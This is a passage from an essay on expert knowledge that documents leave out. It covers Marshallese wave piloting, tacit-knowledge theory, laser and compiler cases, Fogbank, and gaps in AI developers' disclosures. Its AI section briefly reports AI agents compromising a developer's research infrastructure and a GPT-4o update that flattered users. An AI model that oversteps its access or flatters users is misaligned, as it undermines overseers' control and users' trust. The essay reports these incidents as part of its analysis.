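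Winkler's description of the swells holds up less well. The southwest swell that his informants called permanent appears in the wave data only occasionally, between August and December. Language may explain part of the difference. Genz and colleagues point out that Marshallese speakers call an east swell a north swell once it has bent around an island and runs north, so Winkler may have counted one swell more than once. The navigators may also feel swells that are too weak to appear in the data.

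The okar is the part of Winkler's account that fits the physics least. According to Genz and colleagues, even if swells did arrive from opposite directions, their bent crests would cross only a few hundred metres from the shore. A crew that close could already see the island. Winkler probably reported his informants' beliefs correctly, since Joel and others gave much the same explanation for the dilep. But this mechanism could not produce a line of knots for a canoe to follow from far out at sea.

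The buoy may have missed waves that a navigator could feel. It had recorded no reflected waves in the area about 40 kilometres southeast of Arno, but Joel recognised kāāj in rōjep there, and everyone on board felt the wave lift the stern and send the boat surfing slightly forward. He followed that motion until the crew saw palm trees about 20 kilometres from land. The team had taken only a few short samples, and a person who knows what to expect may notice a faint or occasional signal that an instrument misses. He may also imagine one, so finding land is stronger evidence than the feeling.

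### Joel's passage in the wrong weather

In one experiment Joel guided a yacht 220 kilometres between two atolls by traditional methods. Genz and colleagues also describe a passage, apparently the same one, to an island about 200 kilometres west of the starting point. A storm replaced the usual east wind with a strong west wind, and the new swell hid most of the signs Joel would have used, including the dilep. He reasoned that with the swell coming from the west, the crossing waves should lie east of his destination, and he found them there, about 30 kilometres from land.

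The passage is better evidence against Hall's charge of self-deception than any interview could be. Joel predicted where an unfamiliar version of a sign would appear, and following that sign brought him to land. A man who had only memorised a diagram would have looked on the wrong side of the island.

It was still a single passage, and Joel was an experienced captain who knew roughly where the island lay. A crew that can see palms from 20 kilometres away is aiming at a target at least 40 kilometres wide, or at least 60 if it can feel the island from 30 kilometres away. The signs help, but a good course alone might have brought the yacht close enough to see the trees. The passage also did not test the okar, because Joel found the island without following any line of knots.

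### The path between the islands

Joel did follow such a line about 100 kilometres north from Majuro to Aur. He reported a rocking motion where east and west swells crossed and steered from one crossing to the next. The researchers on board could not feel the rocking. They also could not explain why the crossings should lie exactly on the direct route between two islands, or how there could be paths to several islands at once. They considered whether the dilep might be a mental device for holding a course at a fixed angle to the swells, but the navigators insisted it was something else.

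A second group tried in June 2015. Genz, the physicist John Huth and the oceanographer Gerbrant van Vledder made a return trip between Majuro and Aur, according to University College Dublin's announcement of a talk about the work. They compared local explanations with computer models of how islands shelter, bend and reflect waves. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science and Tradition Are Resurrecting the Lost Art of Wave Piloting* lists Joel among those on the voyage, but Waan Aelon in Majel, the canoe school that organised it, says he was ill and that the scientists interviewed him at home. The voyage was therefore not another test of his skill.

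The scientists returned with ideas but did not agree on an explanation. Huth told Smithsonian Magazine that the dilep probably had more to do with how the vessel moves than with the swells. Van Vledder thought the paths were real even though earlier instruments had not detected them, according to Delta, the magazine of Delft University of Technology.

Harvey (2018), in *Parallel paths across the Pacific*, proposes a mechanism based on reflection. Suppose two islands reflect the same swell towards each other and, in the simplest case, are a whole number of wavelengths apart. The two reflections then reinforce each other along the direct line between the islands. They also do so wherever the distances to the two islands add up to the direct distance plus one or more whole wavelengths. The points with the same total form a long, thin ellipse around the direct line, so there are several nearly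 parallel paths instead of one.

The spacing follows from Pythagoras' theorem. If the islands are N wavelengths apart, a point on the first ellipse, midway between them, is N/2 + 1/2 wavelengths from each. Its distance from the direct line is therefore √((N/2 + 1/2)² − (N/2)²), which is very close to √(N/2) wavelengths. For islands 100 kilometres apart and a swell with a wavelength of 100 metres, N is 1,000 and the gap is about 2.2 kilometres. Under other conditions, the widest gap is about √N wavelengths, or 3.2 kilometres in this example.

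A series of parallel paths would explain why a navigator who lost the path could find it again, since he might have reached the next one. Harvey also suggests that the east and west swells Joel described do not exist as such. Parallel paths would resemble the pattern that two opposing swells make, so the two-swell explanation would fit what a navigator felt but be wrong about the cause. But the model leaves out most of the real ocean. Reflected waves carry at most a tenth of the original swell's energy, and Harvey did not examine whether anyone could feel them. Someone could test the idea by sailing across the route at right angles and looking for several paths.

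If something like this is true, Winkler's okar may be a real guide to land whose explanation is mistaken. Similarly, AI engineers may know that a change to training stops a fault but be wrong about why. A questioner who records what an expert does separately from the expert's explanation can keep the record of the practice even if the explanation proves wrong. Winkler only partly did this, by giving a general warning about the explanations.

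### Two experts who disagree

Genz's *Resolving Ambivalence in Marshallese Navigation* compares the models of two acknowledged experts from different schools of navigation and finds that the models contradict each other in places. George's *A Dynamic Pathway and Two Fences* (2023) compares Winkler's labels with those that Thomas Bokin of Ujae and Isao Eknilang of Rongelap gave Genz. On a diagram with two curves and a straighter line between them, Winkler and Bokin both called the middle line the okar and used dilep or a similar word for one of the curves, but Eknilang called the middle line the dilep.

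The experts also disagreed about what caused the path. Harvey reports that Bokin and Joel attributed it to opposing swells, while the other school attributed it to waves reflected from the islands. According to George, Eknilang belonged to the second school. Winkler's account is therefore close to what one modern school teaches but not the other. He may have recorded his informants accurately but been wrong to present their version as the Marshallese system.

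George believes all the labels can be right. Kaveia, a master navigator from Taumako in the Solomon Islands, taught that crossing swells form two curved "fences" between a pair of islands, with a shifting line of crossings inside. A crew could follow any of these lines. This is a reasonable account of how the versions might fit together, but it comes from another archipelago and is so flexible that almost any label would agree with it.

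Joel, Eknilang's nephew, worked with both models. In the conclusion that Sdouz quotes, Genz writes that the two models differ from Winkler's account and from each other. He suggests that regional differences, gaps in research, knowledge lost between generations or personal habits could explain this. Even so, the models were similar enough for Joel to keep both in mind, choose whichever suited the conditions, and find land. Sdouz does not consider this a clear result.

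Sdouz is right about the details. Joel's success shows that the models were good enough to use, but not which expert had named the middle line correctly, especially since Joel could reach an island without that line. His success does count against Sdouz's broader doubt that the charts had anything to do with navigation.

### The voyage of 2025

Joel died in 2017, and his former apprentice, Kelen, helped organise the next scientific voyage. In August 2025 researchers and Marshallese sailors set out from Majuro for Aur in a trimaran. The University of Stirling's *Scientists join indigenous Pacific sailors to investigate centuries-old skill of wave piloting* describes a team from seven disciplines. The University of Hawaiʻi (2025) emphasises the study of spatial awareness and its possible use in understanding neurological disease.

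The researchers recorded eye movements, brain activity and the boat's surroundings, and asked people on board to estimate where they were and where the waves were coming from. Explorersweb's *Understanding How Marshall Islanders Find Their Way at Sea* reports that most of them found this bewildering, but that it came naturally to the Marshallese sailors. Hugo Spiers, the neuroscientist who led the project, said he found it extremely hard to know where he was. The team planned to publish its results in the summer of 2026.

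This design can test whether trained sailors know their position better than others in the same boat, and which cues they use, both of which Winkler had to take on trust. It can't show what a chief in Jaluit meant by a particular stick in 1897.

### How an unchecked account became the standard one

Winkler had asked others to correct his work, but the chance to do so at sea soon passed. Genz notes that by 1910 nearly all the chiefs owned European-style ships, and canoes rarely left the lagoons except to reach nearby atolls. Krämer returned to Jaluit in February 1910 as leader of the Hamburg expedition. According to Sdouz, the expedition spent five days there loading coal and taking a few body measurements, and did not ask about the charts.

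Winkler's article gained authority through repetition. Schück's book of 1902 relied mainly on Winkler and Krämer, and Sdouz thinks it made uncertain explanations look settled. Nevermann shortened the same material in 1938, and the Berlin museum still used Winkler's chart IV as its example in 1971. Batchelor observes that after Winkler the explanation based on swells displaced the older one based on currents. Several books that agree with Winkler may therefore all derive from a single inquiry.

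Even careful researchers have credited Winkler with more than he did. Genz and colleagues write that researchers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries "sailed with navigators to understand their concepts of the ocean", and cite Winkler as one of them. But Winkler held his sessions at Jaluit, not on voyages. Genz and colleagues also cite him as having shown that the charts were teaching devices, though his informants told him this and he did not test it.

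After Schück, the literature left out the go-betweens, Kessler and de Brum, until Sdouz began to restore their part in 2010. Readers who don't know about them have no reason to ask how well anyone translated or who was present. An account that names one of them can still get his role wrong. George calls de Brum the traditional navigator who explained the lines to Winkler, but the navigator was Laumanuan, whom George does not mention.

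## Secret, unspoken and unrecorded knowledge

Some of what the Marshallese navigators knew never reached Winkler. They kept part of it secret, part of it was a physical skill, and part of it probably never came up because nobody thought to mention it. A questioner gets no answer in any of these cases, but they call for different responses. The promise of a uniform coat may persuade a man to reveal a secret, but it won't help him describe a physical feeling. Philosophers and sociologists have studied this difference under the name of tacit knowledge.

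### More than we can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". His examples in an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), include riding a bicycle and swimming. A cyclist may know how to ride without being able to explain how he keeps his balance.

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. People are focally aware of what they attend to, and have only a subsidiary awareness of the things they rely on to do so. According to Polanyi, they can tell what they know focally but are uncertain or ignorant of what they merely rely on. If they turn their full attention to something they rely on, it loses the meaning it had for them. A Marshallese navigator lying in the hull seems to fit this description, because he relied on the canoe's pitch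 and roll to judge where land lay. To answer a question about the pitching, he would have had to attend to the pitching itself.

Polanyi's phrase could refer to knowledge that nobody has yet put into words or knowledge that nobody can. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie deliberately cover both in a definition that Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes, describing tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Asking again may help a questioner in the first case but not in the second.

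Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is, in a passage quoted by Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*. Collins sorts it by what stops people from stating it. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe in principle if someone made the effort.
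- Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society more than to any one person in it, as Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains in a review of the book.

An older example of the collective kind comes from *The TEA Set*, where Collins (1974) considers what a pupil must know to use the letter *x* in algebra. The letter means the same in chalk as in print, and on Tuesday as on Monday, but it may stand for a different number in the next equation. A list of every past use of *x* would not tell the pupil how to use it next time. A teacher can teach equations in a particular week, but pupils learn to use symbols over years among people who already use them.

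Collins had drawn up a finer list, with scientists who visit each other's laboratories in mind, in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). His five kinds apply fairly well to the Marshallese case:

| Kind | Why the learner lacks it | Marshallese example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder does not want to tell, or a journal has no room | What a stick on a chart stands for |
| Mismatched salience | The holder does not realise that the learner needs telling, and the learner does not know what to ask | That the shells on a rebbelib need not show where the islands lie |
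| Ostensive | Pointing or touching conveys it, but words and pictures do not | What a knot of crossing swells looks like from a canoe |
| Unrecognized | The holder does something without realising that it matters | None on record, since an informant would have had no reason to report it |
| Uncognized | The holder does something without knowing how, as people speak their own language | Detecting a faint swell through the hull |

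Someone could in principle describe the first four kinds of knowledge, or at least point to them, so they fit under Collins's later heading of relational knowledge. Uncognized knowledge covers much of what he later split into somatic and collective knowledge.

Collins's scheme counts a plain secret as tacit. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that Collins treats a secret as tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships, and finds such knowledge less interesting theoretically. Lynch thinks it deserves more attention because it shows how unclear the line between tacit and explicit can be. Secrets matter a great deal to a questioner because he can hope to learn them by asking. It is clearer to call them concealed knowledge and to keep "tacit" for what the holder has not put into words.

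### Sticks, swells and private charts

The meaning of a stick in a chart was concealed knowledge. The chiefs' threats make sense only if people could reveal it in words, and Laumanuan did so in one private conversation. With permission and trust, people could share this kind of knowledge, and little was lost when someone wrote it down.

Describing a swell does not always enable someone else to feel it. The researchers who sailed to Aur with Korent Joel could not feel the rocking motion he steered by, even though he told them about it. Everyone on board did, however, feel the sign he recognised near Arno. A novice may notice a strong motion if an expert points it out as it happens, but feeling a faint one probably takes long practice. Winkler's sessions at Jaluit gave the navigators no chance to point out motions in this way.

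A chart that only its maker could read is harder to classify. The maker could presumably have explained it, so the knowledge was not tacit in Polanyi's sense, and he need not have been hiding anything. He had made a record, but it was usable only with what he remembered. *Introduction* (2014), a book chapter, reports Polanyi's view that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable" and Collins's plainer version, that strings of symbols have to be interpreted before they mean anything. A private chart is an extreme case. Even though the chart survived undamaged in a museum, something its maker could have explained in an afternoon was lost when he died.

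### Can questions reach everything?

Polanyi's account of awareness leads to an argument that some knowledge cannot pass from one person to another by questioning:

1. A skilled person relies on cues and movements to which he is not attending.
2. He cannot report the things he relies on in this way.
3. A questioner learns only what his informant can report.
4. So questioning alone cannot bring out everything a skilled person knows.

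If the expert could state every rule he follows, the learner would still have to judge when each rule applied and how to follow it well. Rules for making that judgement would need further rules, and so on without end. Naur (1985) takes this regress from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and uses it in *Programming as Theory Building* to argue that skill cannot consist only of following rules. If that is right, even a perfect set of answers would not make the questioner an expert.

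The first premise is hard to doubt, but the second is too strong. A person who cannot report a cue while using it may notice it later, or when something goes wrong. Collins points out that much unrecognized knowledge becomes explicit as scientists understand their field better, but he leaves open whether all of it could. Some people expect the physics and chemistry of the body and brain to explain every ability one day, while others think that abilities such as language are entirely social and will never be explained that way. A questioner doesn't need to settle this dispute, because some knowledge is out of reach today in either case.

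The third premise is true only of what an informant reports directly, because a questioner can also infer things the informant never stated. If a navigator sets a correct course in one sea and a wrong one in another, comparing the two may reveal a cue he has never named. But this takes observation as well as questions, so the conclusion about questioning alone still largely holds.

The regress shows only that answers don't confer a skill, and many questioners don't want the skill. Winkler wanted to know what the sticks meant and how the navigators believed they found land. The researchers with Joel could record where he felt the rocking and whether the boat arrived, without feeling it themselves. Likewise, an auditor may need to know that engineers choose between two versions of an AI model partly by feel, but the auditor doesn't have to learn to make that choice. So the argument is strong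 against anyone who hopes to replace the expert after a few interviews, but much weaker against someone who wants to know what the expert does, what he relies on and where he is unsure.

### Lasers that would not lase

Collins tested how much of a skill writing could convey by studying physicists copying a new laser. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser used carbon dioxide at a much higher pressure than earlier gas lasers. The difficulty was spreading an electrical discharge evenly through the gas before it collapsed into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory first made one work in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between about £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built one of the simpler type could build another in a few days.

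In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed the scientists there and later visited the North American laboratories where the technique had come from. Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked in such a laboratory. Two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser also failed.

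Concealment was part of the trouble. Scientists at competing universities welcomed visitors and answered their questions but volunteered nothing. One of them told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". A member of the original laboratory said that a published article always contained enough to prove that its authors had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it.

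But the experts also did not know what mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes copyists who worked from a circuit diagram and put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (its resistance to changes in current) kept the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they could copy the frame without knowing why it was there.

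Experts could also ask for more precision than was needed. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

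These results don't prove that adequate instructions are impossible to write. Collins said that the set was unusual, because the field was new and the knowledge was built into visible equipment. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. A later article gave scale drawings, coordinates for the electrodes and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. When Collins wrote, he did not yet know the result.

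The failures with middlemen raise the question of whether Winkler's go-betweens could pass on what the navigators knew. Kessler could hardly have taught Winkler to navigate, since he did not have the skill himself. But Winkler wanted an explanation, which an interpreter can convey without having the skill it describes. Collins's physicists had an advantage over Winkler because a laser with a vital detail missing didn't work, whereas he had no such sign that his explanation was incomplete.

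### A program and the people who understand it

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, made a similar claim about software. He argued that a programmer's main product is a "theory" of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He took the word from Ryle. Someone with a theory in this sense can do certain things and also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them.

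One of his two cases concerned a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a particular machine. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B's contract gave it the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. Group B was highly motivated, yet in several major cases it proposed patching over the design instead of using facilities that the documentation discussed at length. Members of group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

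The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who traced its faults had worked on it for years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help.

Naur held that programmers' knowledge goes beyond any documentation in at least three ways. They can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, why each part is as it is, and how best to change the program when a new demand arises. Deciding how to change it depends on seeing how the new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought no one could state criteria for such resemblances, just as no one can for resemblances between faces, tunes or the tastes of wine. He called a program dead once the team that held its theory had dissolved, even if it still ran and gave useful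 results. He said that reviving it from documents alone was "strictly impossible".

That last claim goes further than his evidence. Group B had trouble, but neither case involved a capable team trying and failing to revive a program from documents alone. Naur also warned that revival would be costly and might produce a theory different from the original. That warning is more plausible than the claim that nobody could do it.

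Barn and Clark object that one program may have several theories, and that it must be possible to state them independently of the program. They argue that if running the program is the only way to test whether a theory meets the requirements, the test comes too late in development. This is a good argument for writing down what a system is supposed to do before anyone builds it, but it does not show that everything Naur meant can be written down. The written account may still leave out a person's sense of which new demand resembles which old one. Pansari (2026), in *Retrospective*, suggests that Naur's view may be even more useful now that scattered teams work on increasingly complex code.

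Naur was pessimistic about documents, but his argument is encouraging for anyone questioning experts, because by his definition a person who holds a theory can answer questions about it. Group A had written at length without conveying its design, and managed to convey it once group B made a definite proposal that group A could correct. Lojak did much the same when Winkler objected to the positions of the shells. Group A and Lojak could both put their knowledge into words, but they did so only after someone who knew less had made a mistake in front of them.

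### Bombs from paper

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments have strong reasons both to keep the knowledge secret and to preserve it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the historical record and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to the work. They argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an important though qualified sense, and starting again would partly mean reinventing them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

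The wartime Manhattan Project supports their view that the work involved more than physics. In an article for The Independent, they recall that its physicists at first expected the difficult part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium, not turning it into a bomb. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought the design work there would not be very difficult. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. However, the scale of this work doesn't show that it depended on tacit knowledge, and people may have been able to write much of the engineering down.

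The strongest evidence against them is an experiment in which three young physicists tried to design a bomb from unclassified sources. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore laboratory in California chose the three because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. The exercise suggests that capable people can work out much of a design without meeting anyone who has made one. But the physicists did not have to build their bomb. Collins's copyists also had good designs on paper, and their difficulties began when they tried to build from them.

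### Fogbank

The United States later had to recover part of its own weapons knowledge. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. NNSA had also dismantled the production buildings, except for a small pilot plant.

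NNSA knew the risk and planned two years of trial production in a new factory, but the factory opened about a year late, which halved that time. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The agency finished its first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready while it waited.

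According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, the batches were bad because they were too pure. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the warhead needed an impurity that had been in the original material. They had to change the process to put it back.

The records evidently did not mark the impurity as essential, and the original makers may not have known that it was. If they didn't, asking them for the secret of good Fogbank would not have revealed it. But asking them to describe every step, including how they cleaned the ingredients, might have produced a record of the difference, even if neither they nor the interviewer saw why it mattered. This is a practical reason to record what experts do as well as what they think is important.

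NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for FOGBANK or the knowledge of how to make it, in answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It blamed the ordinary difficulty of restarting production, though it admitted that retirements had made the work harder. But the agency had its reputation to protect, and the title of the Los Alamos article, which NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* gives as "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", implies that knowledge had been lost.

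A better objection is that bad management caused the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the GAO report this way, and GAO found that the factory's late opening matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. Both explanations can be right. The agency needed the trial period because it had to relearn the process, and it then lost half of that period to poor management.

Fogbank's records were poor, so the case does not show that good records are useless. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes the opposite case. The Rocky Flats Plant, now closed, made thousands of plutonium cores for warheads and documented every process in detail, and the laboratory says those records guide its work today. The laboratory has an interest in praising its archives, and it has experienced staff to read them. Still, the contrast suggests that a lack of records caused much of the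 harm with Fogbank. NukeWatch's *Government watchdog finds 3 issues disrupting US nuclear modernization efforts* reports that GAO later found the same weakness with other weapons materials, whose recipes were poorly documented or whose processes were rarely practised.

MSDN Magazine (2016) compares Fogbank with old programs whose authors have moved on, and cites the retired programmers who returned to repair billions of lines of code before the year 2000. It warns that people begin to forget a project's context almost as soon as work stops, and that even a large investment in documentation will not capture everything.

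### Three questions to ask about any gap

A questioner can reduce Collins's kinds of knowledge and the cases above to three questions about any item that seems to be missing: whether the holder can put it into words, knows that it matters, and is allowed to share it.

| Item | Can the holder say it? | Does the holder know it matters? | May the holder say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a stick on a chart means | Yes | Yes | Only with the chief's permission |
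| How a faint swell feels | Only in part | Yes | Restricted in the same way |
| Where the laser's capacitor must sit | Yes | Often not | Yes, though rivals had reason to hold back |
| How an extension should fit the compiler | Yes | Not until a bad proposal appears | Yes, by contract |
| That Fogbank needs its impurity | Yes, once someone has identified it | Apparently not at first | Only to people with clearance |

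The right response depends on which column has the "no". If the holder cannot say something, the questioner has to watch him work, or work beside him. If he does not know that it matters, asking him for anything important will fail, and the questioner needs a full account of what was done or a mistake for him to correct. If he is not allowed to say it, the questioner has to approach someone who can give permission, such as a chief or an employer.

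The answers depend on the person as well as the item. At Jaluit, Lojak could give permission, while Laumanuan probably understood more. At an AI developer, too, the engineer who knows a detail and the manager who can approve its release may be different people. The answers also change over time, as they did for Fogbank once the staff had found the impurity.

The test has two weaknesses. It works only on a gap the questioner already suspects. Winkler suspected one in 1896 because he knew that nobody can see a current in the open sea, but a questioner who knows little about a subject may accept an incomplete answer. The test also assumes that somebody has the knowledge. One of the laser's developers told Collins that he had four theories of how it worked that contradicted each other. Further questions could have brought out all four theories, but not an explanation that nobody had.

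The three kinds of "no" are also hard to tell apart, because someone who cannot explain something and someone who is forbidden to may give the same vague reply. Finsch took such replies for ignorance, and someone keeping a secret has good reason to let a questioner believe there is nothing more to tell.

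## What AI developers know that their documents leave out

Undocumented knowledge about a deployed AI system is what the developer's staff know about the model, its instructions, its filters or its serving software that is missing from the records a questioner can read. The amount depends on the questioner's access, so a regulator who can demand internal files faces a smaller gap than a journalist who has only the system card. It therefore makes sense to start with the documents anyone can read.

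### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scores 13 companies that build large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the research team compiled reports on the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of them.

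The average score on the Index was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points on average, followed by usage data (25%) and computing power (26%). OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model.

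The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall probably exaggerates any increase in secrecy. The team changed all but nine of the Index's indicators, making several stricter. Half as many companies sent in their own reports, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Some companies did stop publishing information, however. AI21 Labs published figures for training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

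When the team showed companies their draft scores, they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Some of these answers may only have pointed to pages the team had missed. Even so, the companies disclosed some of what they had left out when the team asked specific questions, without any inducement like Winkler's coat.

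Studies of system cards and model cards, which are often shorter, find similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90% of 100 model cards covered the technical categories, while the categories most important for safety often appeared in fewer than half. These figures measure only whether a category is present, and a card can have a section on training data without giving the amount of data or its sources. They therefore don't necessarily conflict with the Index, which found technical matters such as data the most opaque.

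*ES-Trace* (2026) audited 26 model cards for models that write code, on the narrower question of how ethically developers had obtained what went into the models. Across 20 aspects of the subject, 55% of the possible entries contained no evidence. The cards covered the governance of models and data most, and social and labour matters least.

Outsiders also learn little about tests run by other outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on this work as inconsistent and notes that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with few details of their methods.

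European law requires developers to write down more than most of them publish. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation covering the training process, the key design choices and the reasons for them. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, provides a standard form for this documentation. Most of the form is for the EU's AI Office, which can request it, and some is for companies that build on the model. Signatories with the most capable models also send the AI Office a report on risks and safeguards. The public receives much less, mainly a summary of the training data.

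The duty to record reasons could help an official questioner a great deal, because reasons are what system cards most often lack. But the developer decides which choices were "key", so an engineer who doesn't realise that a detail matters will leave it off the form too. There is little evidence yet that signing the code makes a company much more open in public. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored only slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

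This is part of a wider move towards private disclosure, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 organisations. The public now knows more about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur.

### Seven kinds of missing knowledge

The Index has a closely related indicator for each of the main things that engineers know and outsiders usually don't. Most of these indicators can be satisfied with less information than a questioner would want.

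| What engineers know | Nearest indicator in the Index | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Data choices | Size of the training data | 5 |
| Abandoned training runs | Computing power used, including experiments | 2 |
| Late fixes | Measured effect of safeguards added after pretraining | 3 |
| Known failures | Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Test quirks | Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
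| Reasons for thresholds | The risk thresholds themselves | 7 |
| Changes after release | A change log | 13 |

Engineers decide which data sources to use, what to filter out and how much of each kind of text to include. IBM was the only company to name the sources from which it had licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. It also published a budget of about $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pretraining run. The Index doesn't cover which sources engineers considered and rejected.

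**Abandoned training runs.** The same budget includes $2 million for trying out settings, as much as the final pretraining run cost. Engineers discard the settings from most of these trials. They know what failed and may remember why, but a system card describes the released model. The number of discarded trials is probably growing. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025.

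**Late fixes.** OpenAI's September report also describes a late change in unusual detail. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training. It later restored the service with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Teams had to reconfigure their work for the new environment. They presumably know which experiments they dropped or altered as a result, but OpenAI published only the effect on total computing use.

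A developer's staff may have doubts about a model that no test has confirmed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later explained that the update had done well in its standard tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers had rightly felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery that could have confirmed their impression. They were much like a navigator who feels a swell that a buoy doesn't record.

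**Test quirks.** People who run a test often know how to get a flattering score from it. A simple way is to repeat almost the same training run several times and report the best result (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Scores vary by chance, so a useless method can look like an improvement. A reader who sees one score can't tell how many runs were tried. The reader also can't tell how many of the test questions were in the model's training data, because none of the 13 companies published that figure.

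Seven companies published the levels of risk at which they would add safeguards or hold a model back. Outsiders can rarely see why a company chose its levels or how staff decided that a model had reached one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model because of "preliminary evidence" that it might have critical cyber capabilities, the category in OpenAI's safety framework that triggered the restrictions. In its account of the decision, OpenAI didn't include the evidence or explain how strong it had to be.

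**Changes after release.** All 13 companies published a change log, but six had not published a protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so customers may not know which version they are using. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that few system cards record failures in use and later repairs. Most also focus on the model and omit other parts of the deployed system, such as access controls, logging and limits on use.

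Developers can keep better records when they choose to. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes the public revision history for a set of AI-generated mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. The day after release, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. An auditor could use a similar log for a deployed model to answer many questions about what changed and when.

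### Why engineers do not write it down

Interviews with engineers suggest that much of this knowledge goes unrecorded without anyone deciding to hide it. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), by Shreya Shankar and colleagues, draws on interviews with 18 engineers who kept machine-learning systems running at companies of various sizes. Several complained that only their more experienced colleagues knew certain things. The engineers tried changes so quickly, and produced so many versions, that documentation fell behind. One described parts of a system that nobody touched because they worked and the person who understood them best had left.

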